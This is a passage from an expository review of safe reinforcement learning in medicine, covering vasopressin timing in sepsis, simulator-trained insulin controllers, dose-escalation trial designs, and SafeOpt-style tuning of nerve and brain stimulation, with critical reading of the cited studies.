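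*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in actual practice. *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, in CHEST Physician, reports an associated 19% reduction in the odds of dying in hospital.

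The method works far better on a question of this size. If the only decision is when to start one drug, an 18-step record allows only 19 possible treatment sequences, because the drug can start at any step or never. The AI Clinician's grid allows 25¹⁸. Many patients will therefore have had nearly the treatment that the rule recommends, so the comparison draws on many people rather than a few with extreme weights. Doctors can also understand, dispute and test the answer.

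Two earlier randomised trials also give the OVISS result some support. According to the same review of norepinephrine and vasopressin, VASST showed signs of better survival with vasopressin among patients on lower doses of norepinephrine, though signs of benefit in a subgroup are weak evidence. In VANISH, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and fewer patients needed dialysis or similar kidney support.

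OVISS still has the weaknesses of its data. Doctors who start vasopressin early, and their patients, may differ from others in ways the records don't show. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its worked example, questions the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Nobody calibrated these numbers, though they seem intuitive. Before discounting, twenty dose reductions would cancel out a death, so a policy could in principle score well by lowering recorded doses without improving survival.

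Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study supports starting vasopressin earlier, which the guidelines already favour, but does not prove that an algorithm chooses better than doctors. The guidelines suggest starting it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50, and the learned rule starts it at a slightly lower dose.

A randomised trial is testing something close to this. VASSPR, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, assigns whole hospitals to add vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches either 0.1 or 0.4, and later switches each hospital to the other threshold. Both thresholds fall within current practice, and doctors can depart from them for an individual patient. A better result at 0.1 would support the general idea behind OVISS, but it would not show that a learned rule,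 which adapts the timing to each patient, does any better than a fixed threshold.

No learned sepsis policy appears to have had a randomised trial of its own. The review by Frost and colleagues, published in November 2026, covered 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare over ten years. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used simulators, and three tested their policies in prospective human trials, for type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. None of the three was about sepsis, the problem that made the field famous. Testing of the AI Clinician has gone as far as a hazard analysis and bedside tests in which doctors were free to ignore it.

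## Insulin: training and testing on simulated patients

A simulator can show what would have happened at a dose that no doctor gave, which hospital records can't, provided its model patients respond to treatment as real ones do. Developers have taken this approach furthest in type 1 diabetes, which has one main drug (insulin) and one main measurement (glucose). Researchers have had a simple set of equations linking the two since 1979. Others simulate conversations to train a diagnostic chatbot, or simulate users to test phone prompts, but words and habits are harder to put into equations.

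People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to unconsciousness and death within hours. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin reads glucose about every five minutes, a control program computes a dose, and the pump delivers it. Users still have to tell most of these systems when they eat and estimate the carbohydrate in each meal.

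Researchers mainly report time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range, the share when it is under 70 mg/dL.

### A virtual patient with a sensor and a pump

The standard simulator comes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova and goes by the name UVA/Padova. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, described the first version. It starts with a meal, which passes through a model stomach and gut and enters the blood as glucose. Two equations, set out by Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, then follow the glucose:

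d*G*ₚ/d*t* = liver output + meal glucose − brain use − kidney loss − *k*₁*G*ₚ + *k*₂*G*ₜ

d*G*ₜ/d*t* = −tissue use + *k*₁*G*ₚ − *k*₂*G*ₜ

*G*ₚ is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and *G*ₜ is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The *k* terms represent glucose moving between the two. The brain uses glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove it only above a threshold.

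Insulin acts on this system by reducing the liver's output of glucose and increasing the tissues' use of it. Both effects are delayed because pumped insulin has to travel from under the skin into the blood. This delay is the main difficulty in controlling glucose. If insulin is given only once a meal shows up on the sensor, much of the meal's glucose will reach the blood before the insulin does.

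Each virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. The first version had 300 patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The adults' daily insulin needs ranged from 21 to 98 units.

A control program receives sensor readings rather than the true glucose level, so the simulator also has model sensors. Glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, calibration adds a bias, and random errors tend to resemble the ones just before them. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. The real sensors were off by more than 20 mg/dL in 8.7% of readings and the simulated ones in 8.6%. Model pumps deliver insulin in small steps, as real ones do.

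The developers also checked that the virtual patients reproduced the spread of insulin responses found in real children and adults, glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and traces from adults in whom doctors had deliberately lowered glucose. In one demonstration, a common type of controller gave too much insulin after meals and caused low glucose a few hours later, as a similar controller had done in people. These checks show that the simulator can reproduce familiar patterns, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of an unfamiliar dosing policy, the kind a learning system will produce.

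### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of automated insulin control. In April, based on simulations alone, it allowed a human trial of a control program.

The FDA had not agreed to anything beyond that. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that it was premature to say the simulator had FDA approval, and that simulation was a prerequisite for clinical trials but not a substitute for them. Tests on virtual patients could rule out bad controllers but could not guarantee that those that passed would work in people.

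There was a strong case for replacing animal tests with the simulator. A small animal study can't represent the range of human responses to insulin, and some failures are too dangerous to test on a living patient. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at full speed and empties its reservoir of 300 units into a patient whose glucose level starts at 110. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell to 90 in 27.5 minutes and to 70 in 37.5 minutes. In one with low sensitivity, it took more than two hours to reach 70.

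The first human trials began that same April in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, with a controller designed entirely in the simulator. Compared with the patients' usual treatment, it reduced overnight episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5 and raised the share of the night their glucose spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL from 64% to 78%. So a controller designed on virtual patients could work on real ones, at least overnight in a clinic, when patients aren't eating or exercising.

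### What the early versions left out

The first virtual patients came from a model that its developers had fitted to 204 people without diabetes, according to Visentin (2016) in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that they then shifted some averages to represent type 1 diabetes but kept the healthy group's variation between people. They made the virtual children by altering the virtual adults again, assuming that children are more sensitive to insulin.

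Low glucose soon proved much more common in trials with people than the simulator had predicted, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014). This error was especially serious because it could let through the dangerous controllers that the simulator was meant to screen out. For the 2013 version, the developers therefore made insulin act more strongly once glucose falls below a patient's normal level, and added glucagon, the hormone that prompts the liver to release glucose.

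Both versions still kept each patient's insulin sensitivity constant, though real sensitivity changes between breakfast and dinner and from one day to the next. Dalla Man and colleagues noted that the FDA had accepted both versions only for simulating a single meal, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic.

The 2017 version dealt with much of this. As described in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018), it added changes in insulin sensitivity within the day and the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have, and extended the simulator's valid use from one meal to one day. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the simulator still handles exercise rigidly and does little to model fat and protein.

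Many reinforcement learning studies use the older 2008 model instead, through a free Python reimplementation called Simglucose, which has 30 virtual patients. Simglucose is convenient and open to inspection, but it doesn't simulate day-to-day changes in how well insulin works for a patient, so policies aren't trained on them.

### How a policy explores on virtual patients

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, used Simglucose to train a controller that needs no meal announcements. Its state is the last hour of glucose readings and insulin doses. Injected insulin keeps working for several hours, so the state omits important information, such as a dose from 90 minutes ago that has yet to take full effect.

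Every five minutes the policy picks a number *a* between −1 and 1, which sets the pump's rate in units per minute:

rate = 5 × exp[4(*a* − 1)]

Because the formula is exponential, most of the scale covers small doses. At *a* = 0 the pump gives 0.09 units a minute. At *a* = 1 it gives 5 units a minute, or 25 in a five-minute step, which is about half of what the average virtual adult of 2009 needed in a day. An untrained system that picked values of *a* evenly across the scale would give about 900 units a day, which is 19 times what that adult needed and would kill a real person.

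The reward has to make low glucose count for more than high glucose, because it kills faster. Most researchers start from a risk formula that Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, explains:

risk(*g*) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln *g*)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The risk is zero at a glucose level *g* of 112.5 mg/dL. It is about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, the two ends of the target range, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. A level 20 mg/dL below the range therefore has about the same risk as one 70 mg/dL above it.

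Huang and colleagues turned this into a reward of at most 1 per step that shrinks smoothly to 0 as glucose falls from 70 to 40. Below 40, the policy loses 15 points and the simulation ends. The total loss depends on when this happens, even though the danger to a patient would be the same. In a one-day run of 288 steps, a drop below 40 halfway through also loses the policy up to 144 points of future reward, while a drop in the last few minutes loses it little more than the 15 points, which equal 75 minutes of perfect control.

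They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy a little at a time. The policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve and draws the dose from it at random, so it explores when it draws doses away from the centre. They trained a separate policy for each virtual patient for 400,000 steps, or nearly four years of treatment. Kovatchev reported that the original simulator ran a day in under two seconds. At that speed, simulating this treatment would take about 46 minutes, not counting the time spent on learning.

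Huang and colleagues chose PPO after a comparison in which it kept glucose in range 76% of the time, against 55% and 35% for two other methods. But PPO's total reward in that comparison, 273.06, matches the figure the paper later lists for its first virtual adult, so they seem to have based the choice on one patient. Results like these also depend heavily on tuning. Soft actor–critic, the method that scored 35%, had done well in a 2020 study by Fox and colleagues, who used 2.1 million simulated hours from 30 virtual patients and reported 99.8% less time with low glucose.

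### Learned dosing in simulation

A simulator can also supply the records for offline learning. In 2023, Emerson, Guy and McConville let an ordinary controller treat the 30 virtual patients, then trained policies on the resulting records, using CQL among other methods. Time in range rose from 61.6% to 65.3%, about 53 more minutes a day, with no increase in low glucose. The policies needed less than a tenth of the data that online learning needs to become stable.

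These records avoid the confounding in the sepsis data because the simulated controller chose doses using only information that the researchers could record. The researchers could also test the learned policy directly on the same virtual patients. The study is therefore good evidence that offline learning can improve on the controller that produced the data, under conditions that hospitals don't provide.

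Many people with diabetes have no pump, so a system can only give them advice. In 2025, Maria Panagiotou and colleagues presented the Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA) for people who inject insulin several times a day and measure glucose with finger pricks. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust both the basal dose, which covers the body's background needs, and the bolus, the extra dose for a meal. They tested it on 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. Compared with a standard advisor, it increased time in range and reduced time below range, and it kept improving over two simulated months. ABBA is meant to keep learning while patients use it, and its slow pace gives them some protection because each change affects only a few injections and they can decline it. But a person who measures glucose a few times a day gives it very little data to learn from, and may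 not notice low glucose at night.

The 2026 controller has the more elaborate protection. Huang and colleagues compared it with PPO alone and with standard basal-bolus treatment, in which the patient announces each meal 20 minutes ahead. The table gives the share of time in each range, combining the finer bands they reported.

| Virtual patients | Treatment | Below 70 | 70–180 | Above 180 | Total |
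|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Standard, meals announced | 0.95% | 69.85% | 32.68% | 103.5% |
| Adults | PPO alone | 1.43% | 69.97% | 28.60% | 100.0% |
| Adults | PPO with safety limiter | 1.62% | 72.51% | 23.87% | 98.0% |
| Children | Standard, meals announced | 7.95% | 66.47% | 25.18% | 99.6% |
| Children | PPO alone | 3.51% | 53.17% | 43.32% | 100.0% |
| Children | PPO with safety limiter | 3.21% | 55.21% | 41.59% | 100.0% |

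The main reported result for adults is 72.5% time in range without announcing meals, about 2.5 points better than either alternative. Not having to announce meals would be convenient for patients. But the shares in each row of the table should add up to 100%, and two of the adult rows are off by 3.5 and 2 points, so the reported gain is only about as large as the table's errors. Total reward gives a clearer comparison. Adding the limiter raised the adults' average from 267.3 to 269.5 out of 288, with seven of the ten adults doing better and three slightly worse.

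The virtual children did much worse on the learned controller than on standard treatment. Their glucose was low less often but high far more often, and it was above 250 for 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% on standard treatment. One reason Huang and colleagues suggest is that children made up only 28% of the training data. That is hard to reconcile with training a separate policy for each patient, because a child's policy would then learn only from that child.

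### The safety limiter and its blind spots

While PPO learns, a second network learns to predict the patient's next glucose reading. Once its typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, the system starts checking the policy's doses. It simulates 30 dose sequences over the next 30 minutes, discards any in which predicted glucose becomes dangerous, and gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. PPO also trains on these doses, so the policy gradually learns to imitate them.

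If every sequence looks dangerous, a fallback takes over and multiplies the policy's dose by

*c* × (*g*/112.5) × (*g*/*g*′)²

where *g* is the current glucose reading and *g*′ the one before. The factor *c* is normally 1 but falls to 0.8 in the late evening and 0.6 after midnight, when a sleeping patient can't respond to a low. If glucose has dropped from 65 to 60, the formula cuts the dose to 45% of what the policy wanted. Below 54 the pump stops.

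The idea is sensible, but the protection has gaps. The first is that it starts late. PPO explores without a limiter until the prediction network is accurate enough, and its doses are most erratic during this period. This harms no one in a simulator, but if a system began learning this way on a real patient, the patient would be unprotected when protection matters most.

Thirty minutes is also a short time to look ahead. In the jammed-pump simulation of 2009, even the most sensitive patient was at about 85 after half an hour of insulin at full speed. A check for low glucose within 30 minutes would have allowed that overdose. Later checks would detect the fall, but by then the insulin would be in the body and the system could not remove it.

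The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as dangerous. In two places the limit is a predicted glucose below 54, and in another it is anything below 70 or above 250. This matters because the fallback formula can raise a dose as well as lower it. Under the second rule, it could take over when glucose is 245 and rising from 235, and would multiply the policy's dose by about 2.4. A larger dose may be right for that patient, but it is odd for a safety limiter to increase the dose automatically.

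The limiter sped up learning and improved control of high glucose, but it did not reduce low glucose among adults. Time below range was 1.6% with the limiter and 1.4% without it, and time below 54 mg/dL was 0.1% in both cases.

### The simulation gap

A policy trained in a simulator can favour doses that score well only because the simulator is wrong, just as the sepsis policies could favour rarely used treatments. More training makes this worse because the policy learns to exploit more of the simulator's errors.

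By the standard rules that Huang and colleagues used for basal-bolus treatment, the insulin for an 80-gram lunch lowers glucose by 288 mg/dL, which roughly cancels the rise from the food. If insulin works 40% more strongly that day, the same dose lowers glucose by a further 115 mg/dL, and a patient who expected to end up at 140 would be heading for 25. In practice the body would counteract the fall and the patient would probably eat something, but training only with constant insulin sensitivity doesn't teach a policy to leave a margin for such days.

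Some problems outside the simulator don't come from the patient's physiology. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* that simulated trials leave out missed treatment, dosing mistakes and other medicines. In diabetes, these would include a pump tube that comes loose or a course of steroids that raises glucose for a week.

One remedy is to train and test on patients who vary more. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller*, a study of insulin delivered into the abdomen, used the 2017 virtual patients and multiplied their insulin sensitivity at each meal by a random factor, usually between 0.6 and 1.4. A harder test also shifted each patient's sensitivity by up to 30% in either direction, which made the controller's starting settings wrong too. A policy that works under all these conditions is less likely to depend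 on one exact model, but it may be too cautious for most people, and the variation covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

Another remedy is to fit the simulator to the individual and train the policy on a model of the person it will treat, but the data this requires are hard to get. The simulator has 26 parameters and little besides glucose readings and insulin doses to set them by, so many different virtual patients will fit the same week of records about equally well but respond differently to a dose the person has never had. Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a model that is continually updated with data from the real system it represents and guides decisions about that system. Balmus and colleagues found no published simulated trial that met this standard.

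Theory offers guarantees, though they are weaker than the word suggests. The basic result, known as the simulation lemma, goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose that a real and a simulated patient start in the same state and get the same dose, and that the chance of their moving to different states in one step is at most ε. After *t* steps, the chance that they have parted is at most *t*ε. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, the policy's total over a day of 288 steps can differ between simulator and patient by at most

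ε × (1 + 2 + … + 288) = 41,616 ε

Even for an extraordinarily good simulator, with ε at 1 in 1,000, the bound is 42 points out of 288. The safety limiter's advantage over plain PPO was 2.2 points in adults. To guarantee that a lead of this size would hold in real patients, allowing for error in both scores, ε would have to be below about 1 in 37,000.

This bound is a worst case. Glucose control corrects itself to some extent, so a patient who drifts away from the simulation usually drifts back, and real losses should be much smaller. Adapting the model to a patient's own data also lowers ε, but only for doses like those the patient has already had, so the estimate may not hold once the adapted policy moves to different doses. Keeping a guarantee valid throughout therefore requires limiting how far the policy can move before it collects more data, which amounts to conservative exploration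 on the patient.

### From the simulator to a hotel

The University of Virginia has moved a component trained by reinforcement learning from the simulator to a trial with people. The component builds on AIDANET, a system that runs on a phone linked to a glucose sensor and a pump, and doses insulin without the user having to announce meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a pilot in which six adults used AIDANET for a week of normal life. Their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time and below it 1.6% of the time. It averaged 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 on the commercial systems they normally used.

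Meals are hard for such a system because it detects them late. The new component, a bolus priming system, is meant to improve glucose control at meals and overnight, still without any action by the user. UVA (2025) says a computer simulation by Ali Tavasoli, a postdoctoral researcher, helped win the FDA's permission for the trial, but gives no figures from the simulation. The FDA played the same role as in 2008.

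The trial, registered as NCT06728059, was designed for 16 adults and had three stages. In the first week, they would use ordinary AIDANET at home to give the researchers a baseline and the control algorithm its starting values for each person. They would then spend three days and two nights under supervision in a hotel, using ordinary AIDANET for 18 hours and the new version for 18 hours, in random order. After the hotel stay, they would use the new version at home for a week while staff monitored them remotely.

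This adds risk gradually. The old system is both the comparison and a known, acceptable alternative, and participants first use the new component with staff in the building. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists further precautions. Each participant needed a companion who lived with them or within about 30 minutes and knew the emergency procedures. The trial excluded anyone whose low glucose had caused a seizure or loss of consciousness in the past year.

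The same precautions limit what the trial can show. The people it excluded are among those who could benefit most from better control and be harmed most by a bad dose. The home stage also compares one week with an earlier one, so only the hotel stage has a random order. The trial is also small, with sixteen people and seven days each, or 112 days of home use. Even if none of them had a severe low, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one every 37 days per person, or ten a year. A trial of this size can reveal that a component is plainly dangerous and give a first idea of its effect on time in range.

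The registry describes the component as trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that it finished exploring before anyone wore it. The first week at home is for adjusting the system to the person, much as the Michigan doctors adjusted each baby's heparin, and requires no experimental doses.

A larger planned study, UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, asks adults to wear the equipment for about nine weeks, with most study visits by telephone. Tundra Space, which republishes trial registrations, lists 50 participants and a planned start in May 2026. Its listing describes bolus priming based on AI learning of meal patterns, which may or may not be the same component. Even if all 50 used it for the full nine weeks without a severe low, the true rate could be as high as about one per person every three years.

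## Nerve stimulation and drug doses: starting from a known safe setting

A simulator is little help when patients differ so much that no model can predict how the next one will respond. A current that lets one person with a spinal cord injury close a hand may do nothing for another and hurt a third, so doctors have to try settings on the patient. To limit the risk, they usually start with a setting they have good reason to think safe and move away from it in steps, going no further than the results so far justify. Cancer researchers have raised drug doses this way for decades, and newer algorithms for nerve stimulation work in much the same way.

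### Raising a dose a few patients at a time

In a phase 1 trial, researchers give a new drug to people for the first time. For cancer drugs, they usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a set share of patients, often a quarter or a third, have a severe side effect. Researchers accept this much risk because they have traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better, and because these patients have usually run out of other treatments.

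The best-known rule, 3+3, needs no computer. Doctors treat three patients at the lowest dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three of the new patients tolerate it. If two patients at any dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising the dose and take the dose below as the maximum.

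If the true risk of a severe side effect at some dose is *p*, the chance of moving up from it is

(1 − *p*)³ × [1 + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²]

When the risk at a dose is 50%, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 17%, so the rule usually stops the trial in time. When the risk is 20%, the chance is only 71%, so nearly three trials in ten stop at a dose that is well within the limit. The decision at each dose is based on six patients at most and ignores results from other doses.

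The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from all patients so far to choose the next dose. The researchers guess the risk *s* at each dose and assume that the true risk is *s* raised to the power *k*, with one unknown *k* for all doses. They update their estimate of *k* after each patient and give the next one the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. If side effects lower the estimate of *k* from 1 to 0.7, the estimated risk rises from 5% to 12% at one dose and from 20% to 32% at another. One bad reaction therefore raises the estimated risk at every dose. But the estimates may be far off after two or three patients, so later versions forbid skipping a dose on the way up.

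Escalation with overdose control, introduced by Babb, Rogatko and Zacks in 1998, also takes the uncertainty into account. It gives the next patient the highest dose whose chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is within a set limit, such as 25%. Suppose the researchers' estimate of that maximum follows a bell curve centred on 100 mg with a standard deviation of 20 mg. A dose of 100 mg would have an even chance of being too high, so the method gives 87 mg. If data from more patients narrow the standard deviation to 10 mg around the same centre, it gives 93 mg. The limit applies to the chance that the dose is above the maximum, not to the patient's chance of being hurt. Even at the maximum tolerated dose itself, up to a third of patients would have a severe side effect.

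This is pessimism of the kind that offline learning uses, except that the next patient's result can correct it.

### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

Electrical stimulation suits this approach better than cancer drugs do. The same patient can try dozens of settings, the effect often appears within seconds, and switching off the current usually ends it. But the number of possible settings makes the search difficult. If each contact on a 32-contact electrode can be positive, negative or off, there are nearly two quadrillion patterns, not counting differences in strength or frequency.

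*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for such problems. It looks for the setting with the best response, on the condition that every setting it tests has a response above a safety threshold *h*. It needs at least one known safe setting to start from.

SafeOpt predicts responses with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar effects. For every setting *x*, tried or not, the model gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small close to settings already tested and grows with distance. The likely range for the true response is

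μ(*x*) ± √β σ(*x*)

where β sets how cautious the range is. A new setting *x′* joins the safe set if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*

Here ℓ(*x*) is the lower end of the range at *x*, *d* is the distance between the two settings, and *L* is the maximum rate at which the response can change.

Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, and the rating must stay at 5 or higher. At 2 milliamps (mA), the lower bound on comfort is 7, and comfort falls by at most 2 points per mA. At 3 mA, comfort can be no lower than 7 − 2 = 5, so the algorithm may try any setting up to 3 mA. At 3.1 mA, comfort could be as low as 4.8, so the algorithm can't try that setting yet.

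The algorithm must then choose which setting in the safe set to test. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, always testing the most promising setting sometimes failed to find better ones, because it didn't test the less promising settings at the edge of the safe set that would have shown the better ones to be safe. SafeOpt also considers expanders, which are settings where a good result would show that new ones are safe. If the upper bound on comfort at 3 mA is 8, a rating that high would add every setting up to 4.5 mA to the safe set, so 3 mA is an expander. The other candidates are settings that may still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest range between its lower and upper bounds.

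The steps get smaller as the search approaches the limit. Suppose comfort actually falls by only 1 point per mA, from 7 at 2 mA, so that everything up to 4 mA is safe. With perfect measurements, the algorithm could go to 3 mA, then 3.5, then 3.75, and keep getting closer to 4. If it can only measure comfort to within half a point, it stops at about 3.5 mA and never tries the remaining safe settings.

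### From rats to one patient's grip

The 2015 paper describes its spinal application as therapy for patients, but the data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. The researchers compared algorithms using 351 stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, while a standard method with no safety rule soon chose unsafe ones. The algorithm was designed to maximise muscle response, and a setting counted as safe if that response reached a minimum level. This threshold shows whether the stimulation works well enough, but it is a poor guide to whether the stimulation causes pain.

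*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) separated the measurement an algorithm tries to improve from those it must keep within limits. This matters in medicine because raising the stimulation current often increases both benefit and harm.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) went further with StageOpt, which splits the search into two stages. In the first, it tests only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until the safe set stops growing. In the second, it searches that set for the best setting by testing the one with the highest μ + βσ, so it may choose a setting because its predicted benefit is high or because its benefit is still uncertain. A therapist could ask only about comfort in the first stage and measure benefit in the second.

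The team tried StageOpt on one tetraplegic patient, who did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks with a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm chose the pattern of contacts and learned from the patient's preferences between patterns. For each pattern, the team searched through a narrow range of strengths and frequencies. StageOpt tested no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region. After about 400, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

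These results are encouraging, but they come from one person. By the rule of three, 564 independent trials with no unsafe result would still be consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 1 in 190. These trials weren't independent, because the algorithm stays near settings that have already gone well. Practice may also have favoured the algorithm in the comparison with the physicians. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition doesn't improve, but someone who practises gripping for ten weeks may well get better at it, and the algorithm's best results came late.

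### Setting a brain stimulator

Deep brain stimulation treats tremor through an electrode implanted in the brain. A specialist normally programs it by trial and error, often over several visits. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues automated this process in 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, the patient rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and software adjusted the stimulator's settings.

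For ten patients, a clinician set the limits beforehand. For seven, including two of those ten, the algorithm had to find the limits itself using a version of SafeOpt. It began at 1 volt on each of four contacts and could never exceed 5 volts. This version did not use *L*, which is hard to know for a patient, and judged which settings were safe from the Gaussian process alone. Because that makes the search riskier, the team added a simple cap on each increase during the main search. The voltage on a contact could rise by up to 1 volt if the patient had felt no side effect there, by up to 0.5 volts after a mild one, and not at all after a moderate or severe one.

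A standard Gaussian process predicts an average of zero wherever it has no data, which here would mean predicting no side effects at an untested high voltage. Sarikhani and colleagues also had to replace that zero with a curve fitted to the patient's own reports.

The search tested 17.7 settings on average when the algorithm found the limits and 15.1 when a clinician had set them. Learning the limits therefore took between two and three extra tests, but this figure is uncertain because the two groups also used different rules for choosing the next setting, and the 15.1 appears to leave out any tests the clinician needed to find the limits. An earlier system that worked through a fixed grid needed 25.2 tests on average, in different patients.

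Tremor was about as well controlled on the automated settings as on the patients' usual ones. Across the 17 sessions, patients preferred the automated setting five times and their usual one four times, with no preference in the other eight. They knew which setting was which, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Two patients had more tremor on the automated setting, probably because their tremor showed up mostly in handwriting and drawing, which the search had not tested.

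The safety rule also allowed side effects that weren't severe. The seven patients who tested the rule tried about 124 settings in the main search, so even if none had caused a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4% of settings. However, patients were under observation, staff could shut the stimulation off quickly, and the exploring ended with the session. Such a search produces a fixed setting, so the stimulator doesn't keep experimenting after the patient goes home.

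*SAFE-OPT* (2024) tested safety limits more directly, using a form of stimulation that impairs rats' memory above a threshold that differs from one animal to the next. Its algorithm found a high amplitude that did no harm, without ever crossing an animal's threshold, and needed about as many tests as a search with no safety rule. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* searched for the amplitude that most sped up rats' reactions and found a clear answer in all six animals.

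Brain stimulation is harder to tune for thinking and mood than for tremor because the effects are small compared with the noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, cite a study in which stimulation sped up reactions by 0.185 standard deviations. Two settings must be tested about 230 times each before a difference of that size is twice its standard error. In their simulations, standard methods became unreliable when the effect was below 0.3, even with up to 1,200 trials. The algorithms kept returning to the edges of the permitted range, where the model was least certain and a patient would be closest to harm. A modified model that avoids the edges worked for effects as small as 0.1, though in all these simulations the algorithm was given the true safety limit from the start.

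### A budget for failures

SafeOpt applies its limit to every single test, so it can never try a treatment that might fail completely. Another approach limits the running average instead. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked it out for a fictional company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The rule is

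total expected result after *t* choices ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × *t*

where μ₀ is the average result of the standard option and α is the share that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the exploration budget.

Suppose standard care succeeds 70% of the time and α is 10%, so the expected success rate must stay at or above 63%. Each patient on standard care adds 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 expected successes above that minimum. A new treatment that may fail outright could fall short of it by the full 0.63, so nine patients on standard care make room for one such trial. Across all ten patients, the expected number of successes is at least 6.3, or 63%.

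The number nine comes from (1 − α)/α with α = 0.1, and it doesn't depend on how good standard care is. A clinic willing to lose 5% needs 19 standard patients per trial, and one willing to lose 20% needs four.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, estimates the best plausible result for each option and picks the option with the highest estimate. Before using that option, it calculates what the budget would be if this option and the earlier experiments were as bad as the evidence allows. If the budget would fall below zero, it uses the standard option instead. As good results come in, each trial puts less of the budget at risk. Once the clinic is confident that the new treatment works at least half the time, each further trial risks only 0.13, about as much as two patients on the standard treatment add to the budget. Once it is confident that the success rate is above 63%, further trials put none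 of the budget at risk.

Wu and colleagues proved that this caution increases the loss during learning, compared with an unrestricted algorithm, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/(αμ₀). Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the extra loss. A simpler plan is to use only the standard option until the budget is large enough, then explore freely. This does much worse because the whole loss is multiplied by 1/(αμ₀). They also proved that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

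The budget works less well when one decision affects the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that going back to the standard policy may not refill the budget straight away, because the experiment may have left the system in a bad state. A patient whose kidneys have failed on an experimental dose doesn't recover just because the doctor returns to the usual one. The same paper shows that a learner can't be guaranteed to keep up with the standard policy at every moment, only not to fall too far behind it.

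### Better on average, worse for some

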